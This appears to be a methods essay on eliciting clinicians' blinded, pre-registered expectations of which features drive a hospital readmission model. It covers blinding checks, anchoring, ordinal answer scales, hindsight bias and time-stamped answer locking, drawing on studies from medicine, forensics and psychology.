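The list included features from every part of the ranking, so the physicians could disagree with CLOUT, and they often did. On the single patient's features, their scores correlated with CLOUT's at 0.58 on average, compared with 0.52 for a simpler logistic regression model and about 0.71 between physicians. On the population features, the correlations with CLOUT were negative, at −0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for laboratory results. Rongali and colleagues did not find this surprising, because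 many serious conditions are rare and so contribute little across the whole population.

The tests in the paper don't establish the abstract's claim that physicians agreed significantly more with CLOUT than with logistic regression. They compare each model's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another, which was significantly higher than logistic regression's but not significantly higher than CLOUT's. A gap of 0.06 between the two models on 12 features is very weak evidence of a difference. The sampling may also have favoured CLOUT. Drawing features from the top, middle and bottom of its ranking guarantees a wide spread in its scores, which tends to raise a correlation, while logistic regression's scores for the same features might have been bunched together. Drawing half of the features from each model's ranking would have been fairer.

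### When the experts' answers reach the model

An expert's judgement can also contaminate the model's output, as the trial by Everett and colleagues showed. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first diagnosed the case alone. It then received the same case with an expert clinician's list of diagnoses and suggested next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

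The model shared three or more diagnoses with the clinician in 65.8% of runs when it worked alone, and in 93.5% after it had seen the clinician's reasoning. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Two independent analyses of the same case often agree, so only the rise of about 28 points in diagnoses measures the effect of exposure. The rise was far larger in cases from that earlier trial, from 8.3% to 79.4%.

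Some of this influence was useful, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, and the models found that diagnosis more often after seeing the list. Lopez and colleagues therefore also tried reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average than when they worked alone, and GPT-4o included it almost 30 points less often. A developer who compared such a model with the clinician who had misled it would record their shared error as agreement.

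As with the fingerprint examiners, instructing the models to be independent did not make them so. Some were much less affected than others, and adding a sentence in which the clinician expressed doubt recovered most of the lost accuracy in the three models the researchers tried it on. For the most easily influenced models, Lopez and colleagues advise getting the model's diagnosis before entering any human reasoning. In a validation study, the clinicians' answers can also reach the model in less obvious ways, such as through a conversation still open from an earlier case, or a case summary in which a clinician has already written "probably heart failure".

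The readmission model doesn't read text, so the clinicians' answers can influence its explanation only through the developers. A developer who knows that the clinicians ranked kidney function first might try a second explanation method when SHAP ranks it seventh, or merge two laboratory columns to move kidney function up the ranking. To rule this out, the developers save and date the final explanation before anyone opens the clinicians' answers. The developers and clinicians can work from the same cases without seeing each other's results, so the study can blind both groups at once.

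### Testing whether the blinding held

Developers who say their experts were blind should also report what they hid, from whom and how, and then check whether the blinding worked. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) covers 18 trials in which assessors rated the outcomes. All 18 reported blinding, but five did not explain how they maintained it.

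In clinical trials, researchers check whether blinding worked by asking people to guess which treatment a patient received. The developers could instead show each clinician two rankings of the same features, the model's and a decoy with several features swapped, and ask which is the model's. They should ask after the clinicians have recorded their expectations and before revealing the output, and include "don't know" as an option.

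Bang's blinding index, which the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues introduced in 2004, summarises the answers:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone who answered

If 14 of 30 clinicians guess right, 8 guess wrong and 8 don't know, the index is (14 − 8) / 30 = 0.2. It would be 0 if equal numbers guessed right and wrong, 1 if everyone guessed right, and −1 if everyone guessed wrong. A result of 0.2 is what one would expect if six clinicians knew the answer and the other 24 split evenly between right, wrong and "don't know".

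An index near zero from a small panel is weak evidence that blinding worked. With only thirty clinicians, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the result is compatible with perfect blinding and also with half of the clinicians having known the ranking.

A high index doesn't prove a leak either. If the model is any good, a clinician can pick out its ranking by choosing the more sensible one. Similarly, patients who recover in a drug trial may guess correctly that they received the real drug. To tell knowledge from leakage, the developers can ask the same question of similar clinicians who never saw any of the study materials, including the questionnaire. If these outsiders also score about 0.2, the materials probably didn't reveal which ranking was the model's. If they score close to zero, something in the materials probably did, and asking the study's clinicians why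 they chose as they did may reveal what it was. This comparison needs larger groups than a single index does, since both figures are uncertain.

The index is also an average, so five clinicians who have read a paper about the model can go unnoticed among 25 who haven't. Developers should still ask experts directly about prior knowledge.

### Does blinding take away useful context?

Clinicians sometimes object that they never judge a patient with half the information missing, and that an answer given that way doesn't represent their expertise. Forensic examiners could make the same objection. Dror and colleagues answer in their 2015 proposal that sequential unmasking delays relevant information but does not withhold it. The examiner sees the suspect's print after documenting the crime-scene print. In the readmission study, clinicians have every fact about the patients from the start and wait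 only for the model's account of those facts.

The objection is stronger when developers misjudge what clinicians need. A footnote about ventilated patients' coma scores, for example, might have prevented some of the disagreements in the study by Gennatas and colleagues. Clinicians should therefore know from the start how the hospital records a feature.

However, such notes can reveal which features the model uses. If the questionnaire explains only how the hospital records the day of discharge, clinicians will suspect that the day of discharge matters. The developers can avoid this by writing a note of similar length for every feature, including those the model doesn't use. They should also test the questionnaire on a few clinicians who won't take part in the study, because someone who knows the model well will find it hard to notice what is unclear to an outsider.

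Pitre and colleagues note that blinding takes resources and makes trials more complicated. A questionnaire study is much simpler than a drug trial, and most of the extra work is preparing a longer list and finding an elicitor who hasn't seen the results. Clinicians may also give a worse answer without the ranking, but the developers can capture any improvement by revealing it and asking again.

Hiding the purpose of the study is harder to justify than hiding the ranking, because people usually want to know what they are taking part in. Rongali and colleagues did not tell physicians why they were scoring the features, and Dror, Charlton and Péron obtained consent in advance for a test but kept its timing secret. The developers of the readmission model need less secrecy. They can tell clinicians that the study concerns a prediction model, that they are holding back its results for now, and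 when they will show them.

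## Writing the questions and choosing an ordinal scale

Even when clinicians haven't seen the model's ranking, the questionnaire can anchor their answers. A form that asks for a percentage usually shows numbers, such as an example answer or the ends of a scale, and clinicians may shift their ratings towards them. The harm depends on where the numbers come from. An example answer of 30% printed beside every feature may raise all the ratings but leave their order much the same. If the developers copied the 30% from the model's result for day of discharge, the form reveals part of the model's ranking.

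### What in a question can act as an anchor

Example values are the easiest anchors to remove. "Enter a percentage, for example 30" can become "Enter a percentage". Clinicians who need to learn how the form works can answer a practice question on an unrelated subject.

Clinicians can take a slider's starting position as a suggestion. In *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) had people give ratings on sliders with visual anchors instead of numbers. High anchors and anchors derived from other people led participants to rate too high. Developers who want a slider can leave the line empty until the clinician clicks on it.

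The order of the features affects ratings even when it has nothing to do with the model. *Modeling Anchoring Effects in Sequential Likert Scale Questions* (Hitczenko) describes how a rating on one question pulls the next rating towards it. (A Likert scale is a row of ordered categories, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) A clinician who has just called prior admissions a strong influence may then rate the next feature higher. Randomising the order for each clinician doesn't remove this pull, but it keeps the pull from favouring the same feature every time.

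A long list also tires people. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, varied the order and asked each participant to rate only half of the features (10 or 12), while ensuring every feature received the same number of ratings. That works with a large sample, but with five clinicians it would leave two or three ratings per feature, so the readmission developers would do better to shorten the list.

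Numbered ranges suggest to clinicians what a normal answer is. Options of "under 5%, 5 to 10%, 10 to 15%, over 15%" suggest that 15% is a large effect, while options that rise in steps of 20% suggest that it is a small one. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes part of anchoring to people's reluctance to give extreme answers. If this is right, unsure clinicians will choose the middle ranges, whatever values those ranges cover. Ranges fitted to the model's own results would therefore bias the answers toward those results.

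### A neutral wording

This invented question has several faults: "Recent work suggests that the day of discharge is a key predictor of readmission. How important is it, from 0 to 100 (for example, 30)?" The first sentence states the model's finding, and the example supplies a number. "How important" also assumes that the feature matters.

"Important" is ambiguous too. In the pneumonia study by Liu and colleagues, the physicians and the model disagreed about how important immunodeficiency was. Both could have been right if few of the children had it, because the physicians may have been thinking of a single child, while the model's ranking averaged over thousands.

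A better question describes a comparison between two patients:

> Two adults are going home from this hospital. One has a kidney filtration rate of 45 and the other has a rate of 85, but they are otherwise alike. How does the lower rate affect the first patient's chance of an unplanned readmission within thirty days?

Without the phrase "alike in every other respect," clinicians might attribute the effects of old age and heart failure to the poor kidney function that often accompanies them. The developers should use the same sentences for every feature, so that no feature stands out. They can choose the two values by applying a fixed rule to the hospital's records, such as taking the 25th and 75th percentiles across patients. Such a rule can't reveal the model's thresholds.

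Day of discharge can't be ranked from low to high, and a question that names Friday would reveal the model's finding. The developers can instead ask the clinician which day, if any, changes the risk most, and then how that day compares with the others on the rating scale. They should use the same two steps for other unordered features, including some that the model doesn't use.

### Five ways to collect an answer

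The next choice is the answer format. The table is based on a questionnaire with sixteen features, eight that the model uses and eight that it does not.

| Format | What the clinician does | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | Estimates the change in risk for each feature | Keeps the size of each effect | Few clinicians know such numbers, and a remembered figure fits straight into the answer |
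| 100 points | Divides 100 points among the sixteen features | Forces clinicians to weigh features against each other | Every point for one feature comes from another, and the points show no direction |
| Full ranking | Puts the sixteen features in order | Has the same form as the model's ranking | Forces distinctions that clinicians may not believe in, and shows neither distance nor direction |
| Paired comparison | Says which of two features matters more, 120 times | Each judgement is simple and needs no scale | The number of questions grows quickly, and answers can contradict each other |
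| Ordinal categories | Chooses a category for each feature | Quick, and can record direction and "no effect" | Produces ties and loses the size of the effect |

The 120 comparisons come from 16 × 15 / 2. With all forty columns in the hospital's records, there would be 780.

For the readmission study, ordinal categories are the best starting point. The developers want to know which features clinicians think matter and in which direction, and clinicians can answer that without inventing percentages. If several features end up in the top category, paired comparisons can separate them, and five tied features need only ten comparisons. Exact numbers make more sense when the developers need the size of an effect and the experts estimate such sizes in their work, as pathologists do with the percentage of tumour cells.

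### Three studies that scored features

None of the following three papers reports that the experts were blind to the model.

In the pneumonia study, Liu and colleagues averaged the three physicians' five-point scores and sorted the features by average. They mention a ranking by three paediatricians when describing how they chose the features, so the scoring may have come before the model, but they don't state the order.

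The scores recorded how important each feature was, but not whether high or low values pointed to early intensive care. Peak body temperature was among the model's five most important features, and the children who went to intensive care early had a lower median peak than the others (37.6°C against 38.4°C). A physician who rated temperature as important because high fever suggests severe infection would have counted as agreeing with the model, even though they might have expected these children to have higher temperatures.

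In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), three professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud scored the features of each transaction in a spreadsheet. It had a row for each feature and a column for each reason to consider the transaction fraudulent or legitimate, such as a suspicious address. The analysts scored every feature under every reason, from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important). The layout records direction reasonably well, because the column shows which conclusion the feature supports. However, a transaction has 112 features, so each extra reason adds 112 scores.

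The researchers then averaged the scores of the six features that each explanation method had listed for each transaction. For reasons to consider a transaction fraudulent, the averages were 2.21 for TreeInterpreter, 2.15 for TreeSHAP and 2.05 for LIME, with overlapping confidence intervals. For reasons to consider it legitimate, all three were between 1.2 and 1.3, because the analysts considered all features about equally important when nothing was wrong. The paper doesn't give the average for six random features, so it is hard to tell whether 2.21 is high.

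Martin and colleagues call these scores the analysts' priors, but the analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment that showed fraud analysts the model's score and its six top features for hundreds of transactions. Their scores are therefore at least partly informed judgements, and may reflect either what the analysts had always looked for or what the explanations had taught them to look for.

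El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts*, asked four analysts at a credit-insurance technology company to divide 100 points among ten features that predict whether a firm will fail. The analysts filled in their tables independently, but the paper doesn't mention whether they had seen the model's SHAP values. If they had, they still didn't adopt the model's view of its most important feature, a profitability ratio that measures how well a firm uses its assets. They gave it 0, 0, 0 and 5 points.

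El-Qadi and colleagues conclude that all the analysts consider this ratio irrelevant. That is too strong, because the fourth analyst gave it as many points as four other features. The list also contained two other profitability ratios, and the three together received 75 of the 400 points. When features overlap, an analyst can put all the points on the ratio they normally use, so they may give a ratio zero points because they use a similar one instead.

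The points also produced ties, even though they allow much finer distinctions than five categories. A solvency ratio and a profitability ratio each received 55 points, and the researchers put the solvency ratio first because the analysts agreed more closely about it. A fixed total makes mistakes easier to spot. The third analyst's printed points add up to 110 instead of 100, and the top feature's printed total is 90 although its four entries add up to 100. A single misprint, 30 instead of 20, would explain both.

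### A scale with a direction

The pneumonia study shows why the readmission scale should record direction. The scale needs at least five categories, one for "no effect" and two or more strengths on each side, so that clinicians can separate a minor influence from a major one.

| Answer | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strongly lowers the risk | This alone would lead me to arrange less follow-up |
| Somewhat lowers the risk | I would count it in the patient's favour, but it would not change my plan |
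| Neither raises nor lowers the risk | I would ignore it |
| Somewhat raises the risk | I would count it against the patient, but it would not change my plan |
| Strongly raises the risk | This alone would lead me to arrange more follow-up |
| *Cannot say (separate from the scale)* | I don't understand this item, or I don't know its effect |

The scale includes descriptions because labels such as "strongly" mean different things to different people. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), survey researchers have found that descriptions of behaviour produce more consistent and valid answers than abstract labels. A drawback here is that a clinician might arrange more follow-up for a patient who lives alone because help is available, rather than because the risk is high. The test run with outside clinicians would show whether this happens often. The categories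 have no numbers because numbers would suggest equal steps between them.

Without a separate "cannot say" option, clinicians who don't know would probably choose the middle category. The developers would then record "no effect", which counts as agreement whenever the model gives the feature little weight. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between understanding what a feature means and how it is measured, and understanding why it might help to predict the outcome. Clinicians who choose "cannot say" should tick which kind of understanding they lack. If several don't know what a feature means, the developers need to rewrite its definition. If they know what it means but not how it affects the outcome, the developers have no expert expectation to compare with the model for that feature.

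Some features raise the risk when their values are either very high or very low, as body temperature may. A comment box lets clinicians report this instead of having to choose one direction.

### Does an ordinal scale reduce anchoring?

A common argument for categories is that a clinician who has seen "30%" can't write it down as an answer. Whether this reduces anchoring depends on which step of answering the anchor affects. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* summarises a four-step model by Tourangeau and colleagues, in which people understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and translate it into the response scale. Under scale distortion, the anchor affects the translation step, so a different scale should help. Under selective recall, it affects the recall step, and clinicians will bring the same one-sided evidence to any scale.

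Frederick and Mochon found support for scale distortion. People gave a higher estimate of a giraffe's weight in pounds after estimating a blue whale's weight in pounds, but not after estimating the whale's weight in tons. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* describes a similar experiment that used an elephant. Some of the 835 participants also had to say which animal was heavier.

| What people did first | Average estimate of the giraffe (pounds) |
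|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,131 |
| Estimated the elephant in pounds | 1,488 |
| Estimated the elephant in tons | 1,065 |
| Estimated the elephant in pounds and compared the two animals | 1,593 |
| Estimated the elephant in tons and compared the two animals | 1,588 |

Changing the unit removed the anchoring effect when people had only seen the anchor, but made no difference once they had compared the giraffe with the anchor. Clinicians who read a model's ranking and then rate the same features are very likely to make such comparisons ("is day of discharge really second?"), so changing the scale would protect them much less.

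In another experiment from the same paper, people estimated a giraffe's height at 16.5 feet if they had first compared its weight with a wolf's, and at 19.8 feet if they hadn't. A distorted scale of pounds seems unlikely to change an answer in feet. The result was less clear in a version with random numbers, where low anchors reduced the estimates but high anchors didn't raise them.

In the most practical test, people saw an imaginary credit-card balance of $1,937.28 and chose how much to repay. Some saw a minimum payment of $38.74, some saw the same minimum as 2% of the balance, and some saw none. Among those who didn't repay everything, the median payment was $200 without a minimum, $94 with the minimum in dollars and $150 with the minimum as a percentage. By this measure, changing the scale removed about half of the minimum's effect. The averages were $340, $221 and $232, which suggests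 it removed only about a tenth.

*Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested the theory that anchors distort the scale. If they do, an anchor's effect should fade once people have used the same scale for something else. Each of 512 participants compared thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, with a random number of metres for each, and only afterwards estimated the objects' sizes. Twelve other questions in metres separated each anchor from its estimate. Moving the anchor from 1 to 1,000 metres still raised the estimate by about 234 metres, while the previous object's anchor had no clear effect. Bahník concedes that participants could have remembered their anchors or formed estimates while making the comparisons. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, finding effects that lasted and were specific to the concept people had compared with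 the anchor.

Other evidence fits scale distortion better. *Fooling with facts* (2019), which draws on 13,000 predictions from an online experiment, supports the view that anchors work when they share a scale with the answer. Mochon and Frederick asked people whether a camera cost more or less than $6 or $900, and their later estimates averaged $164 after the $6 question and $376 after the $900 question. When the comparison was instead with a pack of batteries or a washing machine, which cost about $6 and $900, the averages were $158 and $189, a difference that could have been due to chance. An anchor without a number may therefore affect estimates less, and a ranking that shows only positions may be a weaker anchor than one that shows percentages.

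Two experiments in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* come closest to testing the response format. In one, 290 people estimated distances between cities by clicking on a line from 0 to 1,300 kilometres, with the anchor marked on it. The anchoring effect reversed: raising the anchor by 100 kilometres lowered the estimates by about 56. This result probably doesn't favour visual scales. In the first experiment of the series, the hint that contained the anchor also revealed whether the true value was higher or lower. If the hint did so here too, people had a reason to move well away from the mark, which may explain the reversal. In the other experiment, people judged how many times a letter appeared in a grid by choosing between two numbers, and anchors had no effect. This is encouraging for paired comparisons, but the task also differed from ordinary estimation, so the format may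 not be the reason.

Developers can also change how the anchor looks. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius et al. (2019) varied how a recommendation appeared before people gave their own rating. In an appendix analysis, high recommendations had less influence when shown as a vague graphic or a simple yes-or-no symbol. Bockstedt, one of the researchers, describes the reduction as considerable in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*. The evidence in the appendix is less convincing, because both differences were only about two standard errors and four other formats showed no clear difference.

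These experiments suggest that answering in categories reduces the influence of a number that clinicians have only seen, and reduces it less when they have compared the feature with that number. Categories do little to reduce the influence of an explanation, which contains reasons as well as numbers. None of the experiments compared five ordered categories with percentages among experts who had seen a model's output, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

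Wide categories can also make anchoring look less common than it is. Suppose each category covers 20 points of risk, clinicians' private estimates are spread evenly, and an anchor raises every estimate by 5 points. A quarter of the clinicians cross into the next category, so three-quarters seem unaffected. But those who cross move by a full 20 points, so the average shift is still 5 points.

Correcting answers for anchoring afterwards is as unreliable here as in clinical trials. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* found that correcting ratings by algorithm worked badly, most likely because the effect of anchoring varies across people and items.

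### What the categories cost

The main information an ordinal scale loses is the size of each effect. Clinicians may choose "strongly raises" both for a feature that raises the risk of readmission from 15% to 25% and for one that raises it from 15% to 60%. If the model treats the second feature as four times as important, the clinicians' answers can neither support nor contradict that.

A scale with few categories produces ties. With sixteen features and five categories, at least one category must contain four or more features. Averaging over several experts may not remove the ties. If the three physicians in the pneumonia study scored all 41 features, their totals could take only thirteen values, from 3 to 15, so at least four features must have shared a total. A tie around tenth place would make the comparison of top tens depend on how the researchers sorted the list.

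Clinicians also use the categories differently. One may call anything that adds 5 points of risk "strong", while another reserves the word for 30 points. The list of features can also affect how they use the categories. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a paper about ratings by language models, raises the possibility that showing many items together leads to answers spread across the whole scale, and notes that range-frequency theory predicts a similar pattern. If clinicians do this too, adding eight trivial features to the questionnaire will push moderate ones into "strongly raises". Every clinician should therefore get the same list, but each in a different order. The developers can also fix the meaning of the end categories with a reference case that the model doesn't use. This case is also an anchor, but it is the same for everyone and gives no information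 about the model.

The most common mistake is to average the categories as if they were numbers, as Liu and colleagues, Martin and colleagues and Rossberg and colleagues all do. Suppose the developers code "neither" as 0, "somewhat raises" as 1 and "strongly raises" as 2. Three clinicians all say that kidney function somewhat raises the risk, so it averages 1. Two of them say that day of discharge has no effect and the third says that it strongly raises the risk, so it averages 0.67 and ranks below kidney function. But if "strongly raises" means an effect four times as large as "somewhat raises", its code should be 4. Day of discharge then averages 1.33 and ranks first, although the clinicians' answers are the same.

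On a scale with two directions, opposing answers can also cancel out in the average. If two clinicians say living alone strongly raises the risk and two say it strongly lowers it, the average is "neither", which none of them believes. Reporting how many clinicians chose each category avoids both problems. The developers can then compare the answers with the model's ranking using statistics that rely only on order.

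## Collecting each expert's answer separately and before the result is known

People who know a result are bad at setting it aside, and they seldom notice when they have failed. Suppose the developers of the readmission model showed the clinicians its ranking before recording the clinicians' expectations. If the developers then asked each clinician what they would have said a week earlier, the answers would be unreliable.

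### Students who knew who had won

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

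Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with different stories and students, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it more likely than students who hadn't, by 10.8 points on average. For each story, three of the four reported outcomes were false, so students could evidently fit the same facts to almost any ending.

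This rise may be reasonable, since a Gurkha victory is some evidence that the Gurkhas had a good chance. Fischhoff therefore told another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. Neither gap was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points, so asking people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce its effect.

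Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The students rated the relevance of each fact from 1 to 7, which makes this the finding closest to a feature ranking. The fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among students who knew no outcome, 5.78 among those who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had. Students who tried to ignore the outcome showed a similar pattern. A clinician who knows that day of discharge ranked second may likewise be unable to recall how minor it seemed before.

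### Remembering a forecast and imagining one

Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) describes two ways to measure the effect. In the memory design, people make a forecast, learn the result and then try to recall their forecast. In the hypothetical design, which Fischhoff used, people who know the result but never made a forecast say what they would have forecast, and researchers compare their answers with those of a separate group who don't know the result.

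Fischhoff and Beyth tried the memory design in 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union. They asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

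Recall can draw on an earlier judgement, because a clinician who rated kidney function "strong" may remember doing so. A clinician who never gave a rating must construct an answer from what they know now. But the developers can check a recollection only against a written record, which would make the recollection unnecessary.

Roese and Vohs also separate three beliefs that people often confuse: "I said it would happen", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". A clinician could correctly remember how they rated day of discharge and still insist, after seeing the ranking, that everyone knows Friday discharges are risky. Such remarks are common in comments on a model's explanation, but they are not evidence of what anyone expected beforehand.

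Hindsight bias can also spread from one item to another. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis and colleagues, 2023) reports that people misremembered their earlier estimates after learning the true values of other objects in the same domain. This is another reason to collect every rating before revealing any of the model's output.

### Physicians who knew the diagnosis

In 1981, Arkes and colleagues gave 75 physicians the case of a 37-year-old bartender with a hot, swollen knee and asked for the probabilities of four diagnoses. Four of the five groups read an opening sentence saying that one of the diagnoses was correct, and the fifth group did not. The sentence made no clear difference for the two diagnoses that the fifth group thought most likely. For the two it thought least likely, physicians who had read the sentence were two to three times as inclined towards the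 named diagnosis as the fifth group.

The clinicopathologic conference, at which doctors discuss a difficult case before a speaker announces the diagnosis, is also a natural setting for this experiment. *Hindsight bias* (Dawson, Arkes and colleagues, 1988) studied 160 physicians and trainees at four of these conferences. Half estimated the probabilities of five diagnoses before the announcement. The other half heard the diagnosis and then gave the probabilities they would have assigned beforehand. The correct diagnosis was ranked first by 30% of those who answered before the announcement and 50% of those who answered after.

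Less experienced physicians showed hindsight bias on all the cases, while more experienced ones showed it only on the easier cases. Arkes later suggested, in a passage quoted in Collins's *Hindsight*, that the most senior doctors avoided the bias on the hardest cases because they recognised that the disease was too rare, or its presentation too strange, for them to have guessed it.

Experience may not reliably protect experts from hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) found the bias in 52 novices but not in 49 professionals when both groups rated an offender's risk of reoffending. But the professionals were split across three conditions of about 16 people each, and with groups that small, a bias of the usual size would reach statistical significance only about one time in five.

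### How large the bias is

Two meta-analyses of hindsight bias found similar average effects. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. That corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If experts' probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of 0.39 is a shift of about 8 points, close to what Fischhoff found. That d is also about half the average that Schley and Weingarten found for anchoring.

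Clinicians who look at a model's ranking could show less bias than that, because Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. According to Roese and Vohs, the earlier of the two analyses linked expertise to a smaller bias, while the later one, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation.

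Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a d of 0.60. The other two failed. In one of these, Seda et al. (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians, there was no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. Pooling all of its comparisons gave a d of 0.12. (The abstract prints a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37, which is not centred on 0.12, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.)

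The bias is real, but its size varies, and nobody can predict how large it will be for a particular panel and question. A developer who corrected the clinicians' recollections by 8 points might be correcting an error of 2 points, or of 20. This is a good reason to prevent the bias by collecting answers before the result is known.

### Arguing against the result

Roese and Vohs describe several causes of hindsight bias. People absorb a new fact into what they already know, which strengthens the memories that fit it but not the others. They also build a causal story, and the better the story, the more inevitable the result seems. A surprising result should reduce the bias, because people remember being surprised, but it can increase the bias if they find an explanation that removes the surprise. For example, few clinicians might have named day of discharge as a feature, but once one of them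 mentions that community nurses visit late after a weekend, its high rank looks obvious.

The standard remedy for hindsight bias is "consider the opposite", in which people explain how things could have turned out differently. Arkes and colleagues tested it in 1988 by giving clinicians a patient's symptoms and three possible diagnoses, then telling them which diagnosis was correct. Asking the clinicians for a reason why each diagnosis might have been correct reduced the bias but did not remove it.

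Asking for too many reasons makes hindsight bias worse. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) used Fischhoff's account of the Gurkha war with 79 students. Those who knew the winner listed none, two or ten ways the other side could have won, then estimated how likely the winner's victory would have seemed if they had not been told.

| What students knew and did | Average probability of the reported victory |
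|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, had to list ten alternatives | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives listed fewer than nine on average and found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the other side had never had much chance. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives. Asking for two did not clearly help in this study, because 54% did not differ significantly from either 58% or 48%.

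Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Some of those studies may have used weaker methods, such as warnings. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, though Weber and colleagues found that raising awareness helped their novices. Considering two alternatives takes little effort and may make a discussion of the model's ranking more open-minded, but it cannot recover what experts expected if nobody wrote it down.

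### Locking the answers

The dependable safeguard is a written answer with a time stamp, which nobody can change once the model's output becomes available. For the readmission study, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Each clinician completes the form alone. It records the time, the ratings, the clinician's confidence and a one-line reason for each rating, and it closes on submission.
2. The person who holds the forms combines them into one file and computes a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
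3. The developers send the checksum to someone outside the project or post it on a public registry, which fixes the date without revealing the answers.
4. Only then does anybody open the model's ranking.

A clinician who notices a mistake can add a dated correction until the ranking is opened. After that, any new rating goes into a separate file as an informed judgement.

A time stamp shows when a clinician answered but not what they had already seen. The safest order is therefore to lock the answers before running the model, or at least before computing its explanation, so that there is no ranking for clinicians to see. This is often possible even with a finished model, since developers can postpone the SHAP analysis by a few weeks. If the ranking already exists, they have to keep it confidential and record who has access to it. If they have already published it, the time stamp is weak evidence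 that a clinician hadn't seen it, and the developers have to find clinicians who haven't read the paper.

The reasons on the form matter as much as the ratings. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who knew an outcome gave more reasons than uninformed students had in the first experiment. Clinicians who write their reasons after seeing the ranking will probably give fuller and more convincing ones, but this isn't evidence that they had those reasons before seeing it.

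### Forecasts of research results

Researchers face the same problem when readers call a finding obvious. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed this in 1949 by reversing a list of findings about American soldiers in the Second World War and presenting them as the real results. One reversed finding was that men from the countryside were in better spirits than men from cities. He gave a plausible explanation for each before disclosing that he had reversed them all.

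DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, proposed recording what people expect before a study produces its results. They point out that new findings are supposed to change people's views, but no systematic procedure records those views beforehand. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, they also noted that people usually judge how novel a result is after learning it, when hindsight bias has already set in. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on reactions to scientific results and again found hindsight bias (d = 0.40, 608 people).

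The Social Science Prediction Platform, which grew out of the proposal, lets researchers collect predictions about planned studies before they gather the data. By January 2025 it had hosted 100 projects and received forecasts from more than 4,700 people, according to the platform. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared more than 53,000 forecasts with the results of the 66 projects that had finished. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well.

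They also found that expertise in a study's field did not make forecasts more accurate, and that more confident people were less accurate. The developers would therefore be unwise to give extra weight to the most confident clinician. Forecasting the size of an effect in social science differs from judging risk factors in one's own patients, so the result on expertise may not carry over. Still, a locked expectation only records what experts believed, which may be wrong.

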